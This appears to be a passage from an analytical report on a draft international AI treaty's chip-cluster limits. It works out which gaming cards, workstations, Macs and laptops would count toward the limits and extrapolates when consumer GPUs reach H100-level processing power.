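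The veto keeps the existing limit in place whenever the two governments disagree. That protects the treaty from a government that wants to weaken it, which is a reasonable worry because the draft assumes the two countries will distrust each other. But either government could also block a lower limit after a breakthrough in algorithms, or a higher one after consumer hardware had exceeded the existing limit.

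### Which chips count

All these figures depend on the definition of an AI chip, which the draft leaves to an annex. Its provisional definition covers specialised chips "designed primarily for AI computations", including graphics processors, Google's TPUs, and NPUs (the small AI units in phones and laptops). Hardware designed for other purposes may also count if people can effectively repurpose it for AI.

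The draft agreement can be read as either including or excluding gaming cards. They are graphics processors, and people do repurpose them for AI, but their makers design them primarily for games. If they count, about 38 RTX 5090s in one place exceed the 16-H100 line.

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains a similar draft treaty. One contributor to the draft explained in a forum discussion that the drafters had deliberately left the question to the technical body. The contributor expected the treaty to cover the powerful desktop cards that NVIDIA markets for AI. They thought banning the fastest consumer graphics cards would be an acceptable sacrifice, but banning ordinary laptops would be extremely burdensome or impossible.

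Unlike the US export rule, the definition also has no minimum speed, so even the slowest AI chip counts. Chips in the same place count as one set even if they aren't connected. The AI unit in Apple's 2022 phone has a TPP of roughly 136, if its 17 trillion operations per second are 8-bit operations. Taken literally, the definition would therefore treat 1,900 of these phones in one place, such as a concert, as a covered chip cluster.

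This is obviously unintended, and an annex could prevent it by excluding chips below a certain speed. The paper already mentions one H100-equivalent as the level above which governments should watch sales of individual chips, and that would be a natural minimum here too. The RTX 5090, at 42% of an H100's TPP, would then not count, no matter how many someone owned. But the minimum would also be a fixed number, so a gaming card as fast as an H100 would count.

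## Gaming cards and the date they reach H100 speed

If the draft agreement exempted chips below one H100-equivalent, gaming cards would stay outside it until one reached a TPP of 15,840. The RTX 5090 has 42% of that. The record of earlier cards is short and uneven, so simple projections from it give dates from 2028 to 2033. Reported delays to the next generation push most of those dates later.

### Four flagship cards

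The figures for the RTX 2080 Ti come from NVIDIA's technical paper on the RTX 40 series, and those for the other three cards come from its technical paper on the RTX 50 series. TPP here is the dense 16-bit speed multiplied by 16.

| | RTX 2080 Ti | RTX 3090 | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On sale | September 2018 | September 2020 | October 2022 | January 2025 |
| Tensor cores | 544 | 328 | 512 | 680 |
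| Clock speed (GHz) | 1.635 | 1.695 | 2.520 | 2.407 |
| Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 113.8 | 142.3 | 330.3 | 419 |
| TPP | 1,821 | 2,277 | 5,285 | 6,704 |
| H100-equivalents | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Gain in TPP over the previous card | | 25% | 132% | 27% |
| Power (watts) | 260 | 350 | 450 | 575 |
| TPP per watt | 7.0 | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.7 |

The 8-bit and 4-bit speeds give the same scores to within rounding on every card that has those formats. NVIDIA also sold a few faster variants. The Titan RTX, from the same generation as the RTX 2080 Ti, had a TPP of 2,088 according to NVIDIA's paper on the RTX 30 series, and the later RTX 3090 Ti reached 2,560. Using these variants would shift the projections below by only months.

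Since 2020, each tensor core in these cards has done 256 16-bit operations per clock cycle, so TPP has grown only through more cores and faster clocks. The jump in 2022 was unusually large because the RTX 4090 had 56% more cores than the RTX 3090 and ran them 49% faster. Moving from a Samsung manufacturing process to a better one at TSMC let NVIDIA do both at once.

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* points out that NVIDIA made the RTX 5090 on the same process as the RTX 4090. The new card has a third more cores running at a slightly lower clock speed, its chip is 23% larger, and it draws 28% more power. Its TPP is 27% higher, so it does no more arithmetic per watt than the RTX 4090 did in 2022.

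AMD's fastest gaming card of 2025, the Radeon RX 9070 XT, is well behind NVIDIA's RTX 5090. AMD advertises 1,557 AI TOPS for its card. If that is a sparse 4-bit speed, like NVIDIA's figures, the card's TPP is about 3,100, less than half the RTX 5090's. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* describes very large graphics chips as an NVIDIA tradition, and AMD didn't build one to compete this time. The date a gaming card reaches H100 speed therefore depends on NVIDIA for now.

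Gaming cards used to catch up with data-center chips quickly. The 112 TFLOP/s version of the V100 has a TPP of about 1,800, and the RTX 2080 Ti passed it a year after the V100's launch. The A100, launched in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992, and the RTX 4090 passed it two years later. The H100 is now four years old, and no gaming card has half its TPP.

### Three periods, three dates

To project a date, take the growth over some period, work out how long one doubling took, and assume that the pace continues. These dates are extrapolations from the specifications above, not forecasts by NVIDIA or anyone else. Here is the working for the whole period from 2018:

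- From 1,821 to 6,704 is log₂(6,704 ÷ 1,821) = 1.88 doublings. They took 6.34 years, or 3.37 years each.
- From 6,704 to 15,840 is log₂(15,840 ÷ 6,704) = 1.24 doublings.
- 1.24 × 3.37 = 4.2 years after January 2025, which is spring 2029.

The same calculation from later starting points gives:

| Period | Doublings | Years | Years per doubling | Date of H100 parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2025 | 1.88 | 6.3 | 3.4 | spring 2029 |
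| 2020–2025 | 1.56 | 4.4 | 2.8 | mid-2028 |
| 2022–2025 | 0.34 | 2.3 | 6.7 | mid-2033 |

The answers differ because almost two-thirds of the growth since 2018 came in one step, from the RTX 3090 to the RTX 4090. A period that starts in 2020 includes this step but not the slow one before it, and a period that starts in 2022 includes neither.

A straight line fitted to all four cards on a logarithmic scale doubles every 3.1 years and reaches 15,840 in July 2028. But the RTX 5090 falls below that line, so the date depends on the next card returning to it.

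The 2018 figure is probably the best of these because it includes both fast and slow steps, though three steps are very little evidence. Even the fastest rate is about half that of NVIDIA's data-center chips, whose 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

### The next generation is late

Gaming cards get faster only when NVIDIA launches a new model, so the date they reach H100 speed depends more on the timing of each launch and the size of its speed gain than on the average rate of improvement.

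Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60 GPUs could take close to 1,000 days* counts 842 days between the last two generations. In January 2026, TweakTown's *Next-gen GeForce RTX 60 GPUs rumored to use Rubin GR20x family* repeated the usual rumour that the RTX 60 series would arrive in the second half of 2027. heise online's *Nvidia Graphics Cards* has since cited a report by The Information that mass production will start in early 2028 at the earliest, which would mean a launch in summer 2028 or later.

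In September 2026, *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that a prominent leaker had also given 2028 as the release year, and TweakTown's *RTX 60 GPUs reportedly slip to 2028* (2026) found that several leakers agreed. A July 2028 launch would come about 1,250 days after the RTX 5090's. According to GamesRadar+'s *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60-series graphics cards could be sidelined until 2028*, a wait until 2028 would be the longest between generations in 20 years.

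The cause is a shortage of memory chips, which manufacturers now prefer to sell to data centers. The 2028 date comes from leaks. NVIDIA has said only that demand for its gaming cards is strong and "memory supply is constrained", in a statement quoted in *NVIDIA RTX 50 Super and 60 Series Launch Timing "At Risk" Due To Memory Shortage* (2026). The same article reports that analysts don't expect memory prices to ease before 2028.

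The size of the next step is even less certain. TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumors* (2026) speculates about up to 30% more processing cores than the RTX 5090. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia RTX 60-series in early 2027?* mentions rumours of at least 40% more performance, presumably in games. It also says that NVIDIA promises data-center customers more than twice the speed of the current generation, but that the gain in a gaming card will probably be smaller. Doubling the RTX 5090's TPP would give 13,408, or 85% of an H100's.

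To reach 15,840 in one step, the next flagship would need 2.36 times the TPP of the RTX 5090. The largest step so far was 2.32 times. The next table extrapolates from a launch in mid-2028, with a new flagship every 842 days after that:

| Growth per generation | TPP of the 2028 flagship | Share of an H100 | First flagship at 15,840 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27%, as from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 | 8,504 | 54% | mid-2035 |
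| 40%, as in the rumours | 9,386 | 59% | early 2033 |
| 54%, the average since 2018 | 10,352 | 65% | late 2030 |
| 132%, as from the RTX 3090 to the RTX 4090 | 15,560 | 98% | late 2030 |

In the last row, the 2028 card falls 2% short of H100 speed, and a slightly faster clock would close that gap. Otherwise, the earliest plausible date is late 2030, a year and a half after the 2018 trend line reaches H100 speed. The delay accounts for all of that difference, because two average steps are just enough to reach 15,840 and the second would have come in 2029 on the old release schedule.

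### Power and chip design

At the RTX 5090's efficiency, a card with an H100's TPP would draw about 1,360 watts. The standard power connector for these cards carries up to 600 watts, and Tom's Guide repeats a rumour that the next flagship will draw more than that. NVIDIA has more than doubled its flagship's power draw since 2018 and can't do so again in a home PC, so future growth in TPP has to come mostly from more arithmetic per watt.

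A gaming card could reach H100 speed even without a new manufacturing process. The H100 uses much the same TSMC process as the RTX 5090 and only 9% more silicon, and it draws 700 watts, yet it has 2.4 times the TPP. The main reason is that each of its tensor cores does 1,024 16-bit operations per clock cycle, four times as many as a tensor core in a gaming card. A gaming chip has to use much of its area for graphics hardware, which the H100 has little of.

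The date when gaming cards reach H100 speed therefore depends partly on a commercial decision. NVIDIA could reach it in one generation by giving its next gaming chip wider tensor cores. NVIDIA's RTX 50 paper describes neural networks that compute lighting and faces while a game runs, which gives the company some reason to do so. But a $2,000 card with an H100's arithmetic speed might take sales from its far more profitable data-center chips. Anyone who projects the date from past specifications is assuming that NVIDIA will keep weighing these considerations the same way.

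### Number formats

A new number format could also bring the date forward. NVIDIA has repeatedly added formats to its tensor cores, from 16-bit numbers in 2017 to 8-bit ones on the H100 and 4-bit floating-point ones on the Blackwell generation, which includes the RTX 5090. So far the new formats haven't raised the TPP of gaming cards, because the RTX 5090 does 4-bit arithmetic only twice as fast as 8-bit.

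NVIDIA's advertised "AI TOPS" rose by a factor of 2.5 from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, but the figure is an 8-bit speed for the 4090 and a 4-bit speed for the 5090. Projecting from those figures would suggest that gaming cards double in speed every 1.7 years, four times as fast as TPP grew between the same two cards.

A number format can also raise TPP itself. On NVIDIA's GB300, for example, the extra 4-bit speed raises TPP by half. If NVIDIA did the same in its next gaming flagship, an otherwise average generational improvement would bring the card's TPP to about 15,530, or 98% of an H100's, but its 8-bit speed would be only 65% of the H100's. A gaming card could then match the H100's TPP in 2028 and its 8-bit training speed in 2030.

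### Cheaper cards

Flagships are a small part of the market. NVIDIA's cheaper cards have lower scores and have also improved more slowly. This table extrapolates each class from its own growth since 2020 and ignores the delay, so the dates are comparable with each other but probably early:

| Cards | TPP in 2020 | TPP in 2022–2023 | TPP in 2025 | Years per doubling | H100 parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
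| RTX 3090, 4090, 5090 | 2,277 | 5,285 | 6,704 | 2.8 | 2028 |
| RTX 3080, 4080, 5080 | 1,906 | 3,119 | 3,602 | 4.8 | 2035 |
| RTX 3070, 4070, 5070 | 1,301 | 1,866 | 1,976 | 7.2 | 2046 |

The 2046 date shouldn't be taken literally, but the spread of dates suggests that a limit of one H100-equivalent per chip would cover only an expensive minority of gaming cards for years after the first one reached it. Cheaper cards may also take longer to arrive. Niederste-Berg reports in *NVIDIA priorisiert KI-Rechenzentren* that an RTX 6060 might not appear until 2029.

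The US level of 4,800 is much closer. The RTX 4090 passed it in 2022. The RTX 5080, listed at $999 in The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*, would need 33% more performance to reach it. The two generational gains in its class since 2020 were 64% and 15%, so its successor could well pass the level.

### How many gaming cards cross the 16-H100 line

The draft agreement might not exempt slower chips, and it leaves open whether gaming cards count. If they do, anyone who owns a large enough group of them must declare it. The limits are a total TPP of 253,440 and, since April 2026, a total memory of 1,280 GB. It is unclear whether the memory limit covers the GDDR memory on gaming cards.

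The rows from 2028 on are extrapolations based on the launch dates used above and the average growth of 54% in TPP per generation. The 2028 memory figure, 48 GB, is speculation by TweakTown. Later memory figures grow by about 43% per generation, the average since 2018, and are rounded to likely sizes.

| Card | TPP | Cards to exceed the speed limit | Memory (GB) | Cards to exceed the memory limit |
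|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 1,821 | 140 | 11 | 117 |
| RTX 3090 | 2,277 | 112 | 24 | 54 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 48 | 24 | 54 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 38 | 32 | 41 |
| 2028 flagship | 10,400 | 25 | 48 | 27 |
| 2030 flagship | 16,000 | 16 | 64 | 21 |
| 2033 flagship | 24,700 | 11 | 96 | 14 |
| 2035 flagship | 38,100 | 7 | 128 | 11 |
| 2037 flagship | 58,800 | 5 | 192 | 7 |
| 2040 flagship | 90,900 | 3 | 256 | 6 |

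The memory limit matters little for new cards, because their owners reach the speed limit first, and more for old ones. It takes 112 RTX 3090s to exceed the speed limit but only 54 to exceed the memory limit, so if GDDR memory counts, the new limit roughly halves the number of these cards that someone may keep undeclared.

Thirty-eight RTX 5090s draw about 22 kilowatts, far more than a household circuit can supply, so nobody will have that many at home by accident. But under the draft, chips in the same place count together even if they aren't connected, and a retailer's storeroom could easily hold 38. An esports venue or a large internet café could reach the limit with 71 RTX 5080s or 129 RTX 5070s.

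Price is a weaker barrier for gaming cards than for data-center chips. At the launch price of $1,999, 38 RTX 5090s cost about $76,000, while sixteen H100s with the same total TPP cost roughly $500,000. The shortage has raised the card's price. TweakTown listed one premium model at $3,890 in May 2026. At that price, 38 cards would cost about $148,000, which is still less than a third of the cost of the H100s.

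### A four-card machine

Some enthusiasts put four graphics cards in one computer. With four RTX 5090s, the computer has a TPP of 26,816, or 1.7 H100-equivalents, which is about a tenth of the limit. The cards alone draw 2,300 watts, more than an ordinary American wall socket provides.

For four cards to exceed the 16-H100 line, each needs a TPP above 63,360, which is more than nine times the RTX 5090's, or 3.24 doublings. The trend since 2018 puts this around the start of 2036, the trend since 2020 puts it in 2034, and the trend between the last two cards puts it in late 2046. These dates do not account for the delay to the next generation. If that generation launches in mid-2028 and average steps follow, the 2037 flagship falls 7% short and the 2040 flagship exceeds the line.

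The memory limit would take slightly longer to reach. Each of the four cards would need more than 320 GB, ten times what the RTX 5090 has. At the average growth per generation since 2018, gaming cards would have that much in about 2042, and a long memory shortage would delay this.

Owners can also get more out of a card they already have. The models an RTX 5090 can run improve from year to year, while its TPP stays at 6,704. Epoch AI estimates that a single 5090 can run open models that match the best models available 6 to 12 months earlier, but cautions that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks.

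## Workstations, unified-memory machines and laptops

Gaming cards have plenty of arithmetic speed but little memory. People who want to run large AI models at their own desks often need more memory, and manufacturers now sell several kinds of machine that provide it. NVIDIA's DGX Station contains a data-center chip, and five DGX Stations exceed the draft agreement's 16-H100 line. Most of the other machines are far slower, but some have a lot of memory, and three Apple desktops could exceed the agreement's memory limit.

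### From advertised speeds to TPP

The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition is a graphics card for engineers, designers and AI developers. NVIDIA advertises it at 4,000 "AI TOPS" and explains in a footnote that these are 4-bit operations with sparsity. The conversion takes three steps:

- 4,000 sparse ÷ 2 = 2,000 trillion dense operations per second.
- 2,000 × 4 bits = a TPP of 8,000.
- 8,000 ÷ 15,840 = 0.51 H100-equivalents.

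HMC Tech's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Full Specs* gives a dense 4-bit speed of 2.02 petaFLOP/s, which works out to almost the same TPP. The card is only 19% faster than an RTX 5090 by this measure, and NVIDIA lists the same memory bandwidth for both, 1,792 gigabytes per second. But the RTX PRO 6000 has three times the memory, 96 GB.

NVIDIA also sells an RTX 5090 for laptops, which uses a much smaller chip than the desktop card of the same name. Its 1,824 AI TOPS convert to a TPP of about 3,650, or 54% of the desktop card's, and it has 24 GB of memory.

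The other machines here use unified memory, and estimating their speeds involves more guesswork. The DGX Spark is a small desktop computer for AI developers. Its chip, the GB10, has 6,144 graphics cores, the same number as a GeForce RTX 5070, according to HotHardware's *When NVIDIA's First Consumer PC Chips Are Coming*. The RTX 5070 has a TPP of 1,976, so the GB10's should be about 2,000 if it runs at a similar clock speed. Scaling down the RTX PRO 6000's TPP by core count gives a similar figure, 2,060. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's N1X Arm Chip For Consumers Spotted In Dell Laptop* (2026) put the DGX Spark's price at around $4,000 in January.

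Laptops with essentially the same chip, under the name N1X, have been on sale since 16 October 2026. The top version has all 6,144 cores and up to 128 GB of memory (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops*). A version with 5,120 cores would have a TPP of about 1,650. Prices start at $2,599, but a laptop with 128 GB costs $5,109 to $7,000 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia RTX Spark devices are now officially on sale*).

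Apple's chips are harder to score. When Apple launched the M5, the first chip in its current family, All About Circuits noted that the company had published no TOPS figures for it. The M5 generation has dedicated AI circuits in its graphics cores, and *BaseRT* (2026), a paper on software for these chips, compares those circuits to NVIDIA's tensor cores. Enthusiasts' tests of the same core design in an iPhone suggest about 1,024 16-bit operations per core per clock tick. *Apple A19/M5 GPU Neural Accelerators* estimates about 1.75 billion ticks per second for the M5 Max, the chip in Apple's fastest laptops. With 40 cores, these estimates give about 72 TFLOP/s and a TPP of 1,150.

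Apple's chips also have a separate AI unit, the Neural Engine, which counts toward TPP. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) puts the M5's at 19.6 TFLOP/s, which adds about 310 to the chip's TPP and brings the M5 Max to roughly 1,500. The M5 Ultra in the Mac Studio desktop has twice as many graphics cores and a Neural Engine twice the size, so its TPP is about 2,900.

The cheaper M6 has two Neural Engines, and Apple (2026) claims that its peak GPU compute for AI is nearly 30% higher than the M5's. Together, these give the M6 a TPP of about 1,000, most of it from the Neural Engines.

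AMD's Ryzen AI Max processors closely resemble the GB10, with a large graphics unit and the same kind of shared memory. The top model has a TPP of about 1,350, which combines roughly 59 TFLOP/s at 16 bits from the graphics unit with the output of an AI unit that AMD rates at 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

The table shows how many of each machine it takes to exceed the two limits in the draft agreement. It counts all of a machine's memory, which is the broadest reading of the memory limit. For the unified-memory machines, it uses the speed estimates above.

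| Machine | TPP | H100-equivalents | Most memory (GB) | Units to exceed 16 H100-equivalents | Units to exceed 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DGX Station | 60,000 | 3.8 | 748 | 5 | 2 |
| RTX PRO 6000 card | 8,000 | 0.51 | 96 | 32 | 14 |
| RTX 5090 laptop chip | 3,650 | 0.23 | 24 | 70 | 54 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 2,900 | 0.18 | 512 | about 90 | 3 |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 2,000 | 0.13 | 128 | about 130 | 11 |
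| N1X laptop | 2,000 | 0.13 | 128 | about 130 | 11 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 1,500 | 0.09 | 128 | about 170 | 11 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max PC | 1,350 | 0.09 | 128 | about 190 | 11 |
| MacBook Pro, M6 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 32 | about 250 | 41 |

Only the DGX Station and the RTX PRO 6000 reach the US export level of 4,800. The rest are consumer products that fall below it. A Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory gets the same score as one with 96 GB.

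### The DGX Station

The DGX Station is a deskside computer with one Blackwell Ultra chip, the design used in NVIDIA's GB300 servers. NVIDIA advertises "up to 20 petaFLOPS" in the machine's August 2026 data sheet. That figure includes sparsity, which speeds up this chip's 4-bit arithmetic by only a third, rather than doubling it as on a gaming card. The dense speed is therefore 15 petaFLOP/s, the same as in the servers, so the TPP is again 60,000.

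The data sheet gives the dense figure as 15 petaFLOP/s, but a footnote mark directly follows the 15, so it becomes "153" when someone copies the text. At 153 petaFLOP/s, a single DGX Station would equal 39 H100s.

Measured by 8-bit speed, the DGX Station is worth only 2.5 H100s, and an owner would need seven to exceed the line.

Four DGX Stations have a combined TPP of 240,000, which is 95% of the limit. But each has free expansion slots, and NVIDIA supports adding an RTX PRO 6000 graphics card. A laboratory that complied when it bought the four machines could therefore exceed the limit by buying cards for two of them, which would bring the total to 256,000. In 1995, Goodman and colleagues described much the same problem with expandable servers.

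The DGX Station is too expensive for homes. Bizon's *AI Station with NVIDIA GB300 Grace Blackwell Ultra Desktop Superchip*, a seller's page, lists the machine from $123,251. Five would cost about $616,000, more than the price of sixteen H100s in mid-2025. But a small company can buy one about as easily as any other workstation. Tom's Hardware (2026) names Asus, Dell, Gigabyte, MSI, Supermicro and HP as suppliers, and Bizon had sold out three batches. The machine draws 1,600 watts, close to the limit of an ordinary American wall socket, so it doesn't need a server room. An inspector looking for undeclared chips would therefore have to check offices as well as data centers.

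The DGX Station's chip is a data-center design, so exporting the machine to China almost certainly requires a licence. The chip also doesn't qualify for case-by-case review under the January 2026 policy, because it has nearly three times the permitted TPP and a memory bandwidth of 7.1 terabytes per second, above the limit of 6.5.

### How the memory limit reverses the ranking

An RTX PRO 6000 is almost three times as fast as a Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra, so it takes about three times as many Mac Studios to exceed the speed limit. Exceeding the 1,280 GB memory limit takes fourteen RTX PRO 6000 cards but only three Mac Studios with 512 GB each, if their shared memory counts.

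Here are the smallest sets of several machines that would exceed the memory limit:

| Set | Memory (GB) | Combined TPP | H100-equivalents | Share of the speed limit | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 DGX Stations | 1,496 | 120,000 | 7.6 | 47% | $247,000 |
| 3 Mac Studios, 512 GB | 1,536 | 8,700 | 0.55 | 3% | $67,000 |
| 11 DGX Sparks | 1,408 | 22,000 | 1.4 | 9% | $44,000 |
| 11 MacBook Pros, M5 Max, 128 GB | 1,408 | 16,500 | 1.0 | 7% | $81,000 |

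The three Mac Studios together have about half the arithmetic speed of one H100. Even at 50% of peak speed, they would take about seven months to do 10^22 FLOP, the amount at which a training run first needs approval. Sixteen H100s would take a week.

People buy such machines mainly to run trained models, for which memory matters more. Apple promotes the M5 Ultra for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. *BaseRT* reports tests on an M5 Pro in which using the new AI circuits made prompt processing up to 6.4 times as fast as with a popular existing program, but memory bandwidth limited the gains in generating the answer.

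Buyers already pay $22,299 for a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, including $15,500 for the upgrade from 96 GB (Miller, 2026, *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*). Few private buyers will own three. People are more likely to exceed the limit by accident with laptops. A 16-inch MacBook Pro with an M5 Max and 128 GB costs about $7,400, based on the itemised prices in Engadget's *Apple's new MacBook Pro tops out at $15K* (2026). A film studio or software company could easily have eleven of those in one office, enough to count as one set under the draft.

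Ordinary laptops can also exceed the 1,280 GB threshold. It takes 41 M6 MacBook Pros with 32 GB of memory each, or 81 with 16 GB. The 14-inch model starts at $1,999 and has at most 32 GB, according to Popular Science's *Apple just dropped the AI-oriented M6 chip into the iMac*. On the broadest reading, the laptops students bring to a university lecture could therefore count as a covered chip cluster.

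The shortage of memory chips may delay this somewhat, because most people will buy less memory while it stays so expensive. Engadget reports that the price of one MacBook Pro configuration rose from $7,349 in March 2026 to $10,149 by the end of June, with no change to the hardware.

### Does shared memory count?

As MIRI words it, the limit could cover only HBM or any "accelerator memory". The number of machines that exceed it depends on the reading:

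| What counts | DGX Stations to exceed the limit | RTX PRO 6000 cards | 512 GB Mac Studios | DGX Sparks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only HBM | 6 | never | never | never |
| HBM and the GDDR on graphics cards | 6 | 14 | never | never |
| All memory the AI chip can use | 2 | 14 | 3 | 11 |

"Never" refers to the memory limit alone, since enough of any of these machines would still exceed the speed limit.

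How much of the DGX Station's memory counts toward the memory limit depends heavily on how the limit is read, because the machine has two kinds. Its AI chip has 252 GB of HBM, slightly less than the 288 GB of the server version, and its main processor has 496 GB of ordinary memory. The ordinary memory is about eighteen times slower, but the AI chip can use it over a fast link, and NVIDIA markets the two together as 748 GB of "coherent memory". NVIDIA also offers the option of linking two DGX Stations for "over 1.4 TB". On the broadest reading, that pair exceeds the memory limit. If only HBM counts, even five machines together are 20 GB below it, though they exceed the speed limit.

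Apple adds to the confusion by calling its memory "high-bandwidth unified memory" in its press release. The M5 Ultra's memory moves 1.2 terabytes per second, about a third of the H100's rate and less than an RTX 5090's. A treaty would need a technical definition of HBM, since an inspector could otherwise mistake Apple's memory for it.

Windows users can reserve up to 96 GB of a 128 GB AMD machine for the graphics unit. If only the reserved memory counted, it would take fourteen of these PCs to exceed the limit, instead of eleven, but their owners could change the total in a settings menu.

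The limit is meant to make secret training on many small sets of chips harder, which supports a reading between the two extremes. MIRI estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost and forces the evader to use five times as many sets. If only HBM counted, the evader could avoid the limit by switching from data-center chips to workstation cards. Someone could keep 31 RTX PRO 6000 cards undeclared, with almost the full speed of sixteen H100s and 2,976 GB of memory, more than twice the limit. Such a setup wouldn't be exotic, since NVIDIA sells a lower-power version of the card for workstations with up to four of them.

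Counting the unified memory of Macs and laptops would do much less to stop evasion. A Mac Studio has 512 GB of memory but less than a fifth of an H100's speed, so matching the speed of a set of sixteen H100s would take about 90 of them and cost $2 million, which makes them a poor way to train a model in secret. MIRI also writes that the agreement was meant to be one that ordinary people would never violate by accident. If unified memory counted, an office with eleven expensive laptops would violate it that way.

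The rule about networks can't exclude these machines. MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second as a test for connected chips because it is faster than almost any home internet connection, but two computers on the same desk don't need the internet to connect. The new Mac Studio's ports carry up to 120 gigabits per second, and Apple promotes clusters of four, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple just announced the new Mac Studio with M5 Ultra*. Digital Trends' *Apple’s M5 Ultra Mac Studio gets a huge AI boost* (2026) adds that they can pool their memory. Four machines with 512 GB each together have 2,048 GB, well over the limit on the broad reading, and about three-quarters of the arithmetic speed of an H100.

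A minimum speed per chip would solve most of this. If the memory limit ignored chips with a TPP below 4,800, for example, it would still cover the DGX Station, the RTX PRO 6000 and the RTX 5090, but none of the unified-memory machines in the table. A minimum of one H100-equivalent would also exempt the two graphics cards and reopen the gap.

### When one laptop reaches H100 speed

The fastest laptop chip in the table, the laptop version of the RTX 5090, has 23% of an H100's TPP. To match an H100, a laptop needs 4.3 times as much, or 2.12 doublings. The dates below are extrapolations, and they depend mostly on the rate of growth one assumes:

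| Starting point | TPP | Assumed growth | Years per doubling | Date of H100 parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 Max, March 2026 | 1,500 | Apple's claimed AI gains since 2021 | 1.5 | 2031 |
| RTX 5090 laptop chip, March 2025 | 3,650 | Desktop gaming flagships since 2018 | 3.4 | 2032 |
| RTX 5090 laptop chip, March 2025 | 3,650 | Its own gain over the RTX 4090 laptop chip | 5.2 | 2036 |
| Apple M5 Max, March 2026 | 1,500 | Apple's claimed gains before the M5 | 3.0 | 2036 |
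| NVIDIA N1X, October 2026 | 2,000 | Desktop gaming flagships since 2018 | 3.4 | 2036 |

The 2031 date is the least credible. In March 2026, Apple (2026) claimed up to eight times the AI performance of its M1 laptops, which is three doublings in about four and a half years. But it also claimed up to four times the performance of the previous generation, so two of those three doublings came from a single change that Apple can't repeat, adding AI circuits to its graphics cores for the first time. Apple had been far behind. *Rigel* (2026) found that the graphics unit in the previous generation's M4 Max reached 14.8 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and ran slightly slower at 8 bits, because it had no circuits for 8-bit arithmetic.

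The 2032 date has a different problem. More than half of the growth in desktop flagships since 2018 came from higher power consumption, and a laptop can't follow them because its battery, charger and fans have to stay small. The RTX 5090 laptop chip draws up to about 150 watts, the same as its predecessor. For the N1X, ABP Live's *Nvidia N1 & N1X Chips Are Coming* repeats leaked figures of 45 to 80 watts. Here is how much arithmetic each design does per watt, and how much a laptop would need:

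| Hardware | TPP | Power (watts) | TPP per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 desktop card | 6,704 | 575 | 12 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 700 | 23 |
| RTX 5090 laptop chip | 3,650 | 150 | 24 |
| NVIDIA N1X | 2,000 | 80 | 25 |
| DGX Station, whole machine | 60,000 | 1,600 | 38 |
| Future large laptop at H100 speed | 15,840 | 150 | 106 |
| Future thin laptop at H100 speed | 15,840 | 80 | 198 |

Even at the DGX Station's efficiency, a chip would need more than 400 watts to match an H100's TPP. To do so within its power limit, a large gaming laptop would need nearly three times that efficiency, and a thin one more than five times. The TPP per watt of desktop flagships rose by only 67% between 2018 and 2025. If laptop chips improved at that pace within 150 watts, they would reach the H100's TPP around 2043.

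The record for the laptop chips themselves is better. The RTX 5090 laptop chip has about 33% more TPP than the RTX 4090 laptop chip at the same maximum power. If that trend continues smoothly, laptop chips will match an H100 in 2036. This is probably the most useful of these dates, but it rests on a single step between two products, and it is somewhat early because the next generation of gaming chips is late. If laptop versions follow the launch schedule assumed earlier for the desktop cards and each gains 33%, the 2037 model reaches 96% of an H100's TPP and the 2040 model exceeds it.

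As with desktop cards, a change in chip design could bring the date forward. The GB300's extra 4-bit speed would bring it forward by about three years.

A laptop can also match an H100 on paper but run slower in practice. A thin laptop that overheats after a few minutes gets the same TPP as a thick one with the same chip. Tom's Hardware reports in *Save $200 with surprising deals on new Nvidia RTX Spark-powered Asus ProArt* that the N1X's performance is "dramatically influenced by the chassis". It also found that the N1X currently performs below its specifications, at about the level of a cheaper laptop chip, probably because Windows has to translate programs written for other processors.

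Laptops will reach the US export level of 4,800 much sooner. Another 33% gain would give the next RTX laptop flagship a TPP of about 4,850, just 1% too high to ship to China without notifying BIS. NVIDIA may well make the chip slightly slower, as it did with its desktop cards for China.

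## Training on gaming cards and on data-center chips of equal rated speed

Thirty-eight RTX 5090s have the same total TPP as 16 H100s, to within 1%, but they are much less suited to training AI models. In the arithmetic that training normally uses, the gaming cards' combined speed is half that of the H100s, and the links between them are much slower.

The figures for the RTX 5090 come from NVIDIA's technical paper on the RTX 50 series. Those for the H100 come mostly from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips.

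| | 38 RTX 5090s | 16 H100s | Gaming cards as a share of the H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 254,752 | 253,440 | 101% |
| 16-bit speed in training (TFLOP/s) | 7,961 | 15,840 | 50% |
| 8-bit speed in training (TFLOP/s) | 15,922 | 31,680 | 50% |
| Total memory (GB) | 1,216 | 1,280 | 95% |
| Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 68 | 54 | 127% |
| Link per chip, both directions (GB/s) | 128 | 900 | 14% |
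| Power, chips only (kW) | 21.9 | 11.2 | 195% |
| Price, chips only | $76,000 | $400,000–480,000 | 16–19% |
| Servers, at eight chips each | 5 | 2 | |

### Accumulation

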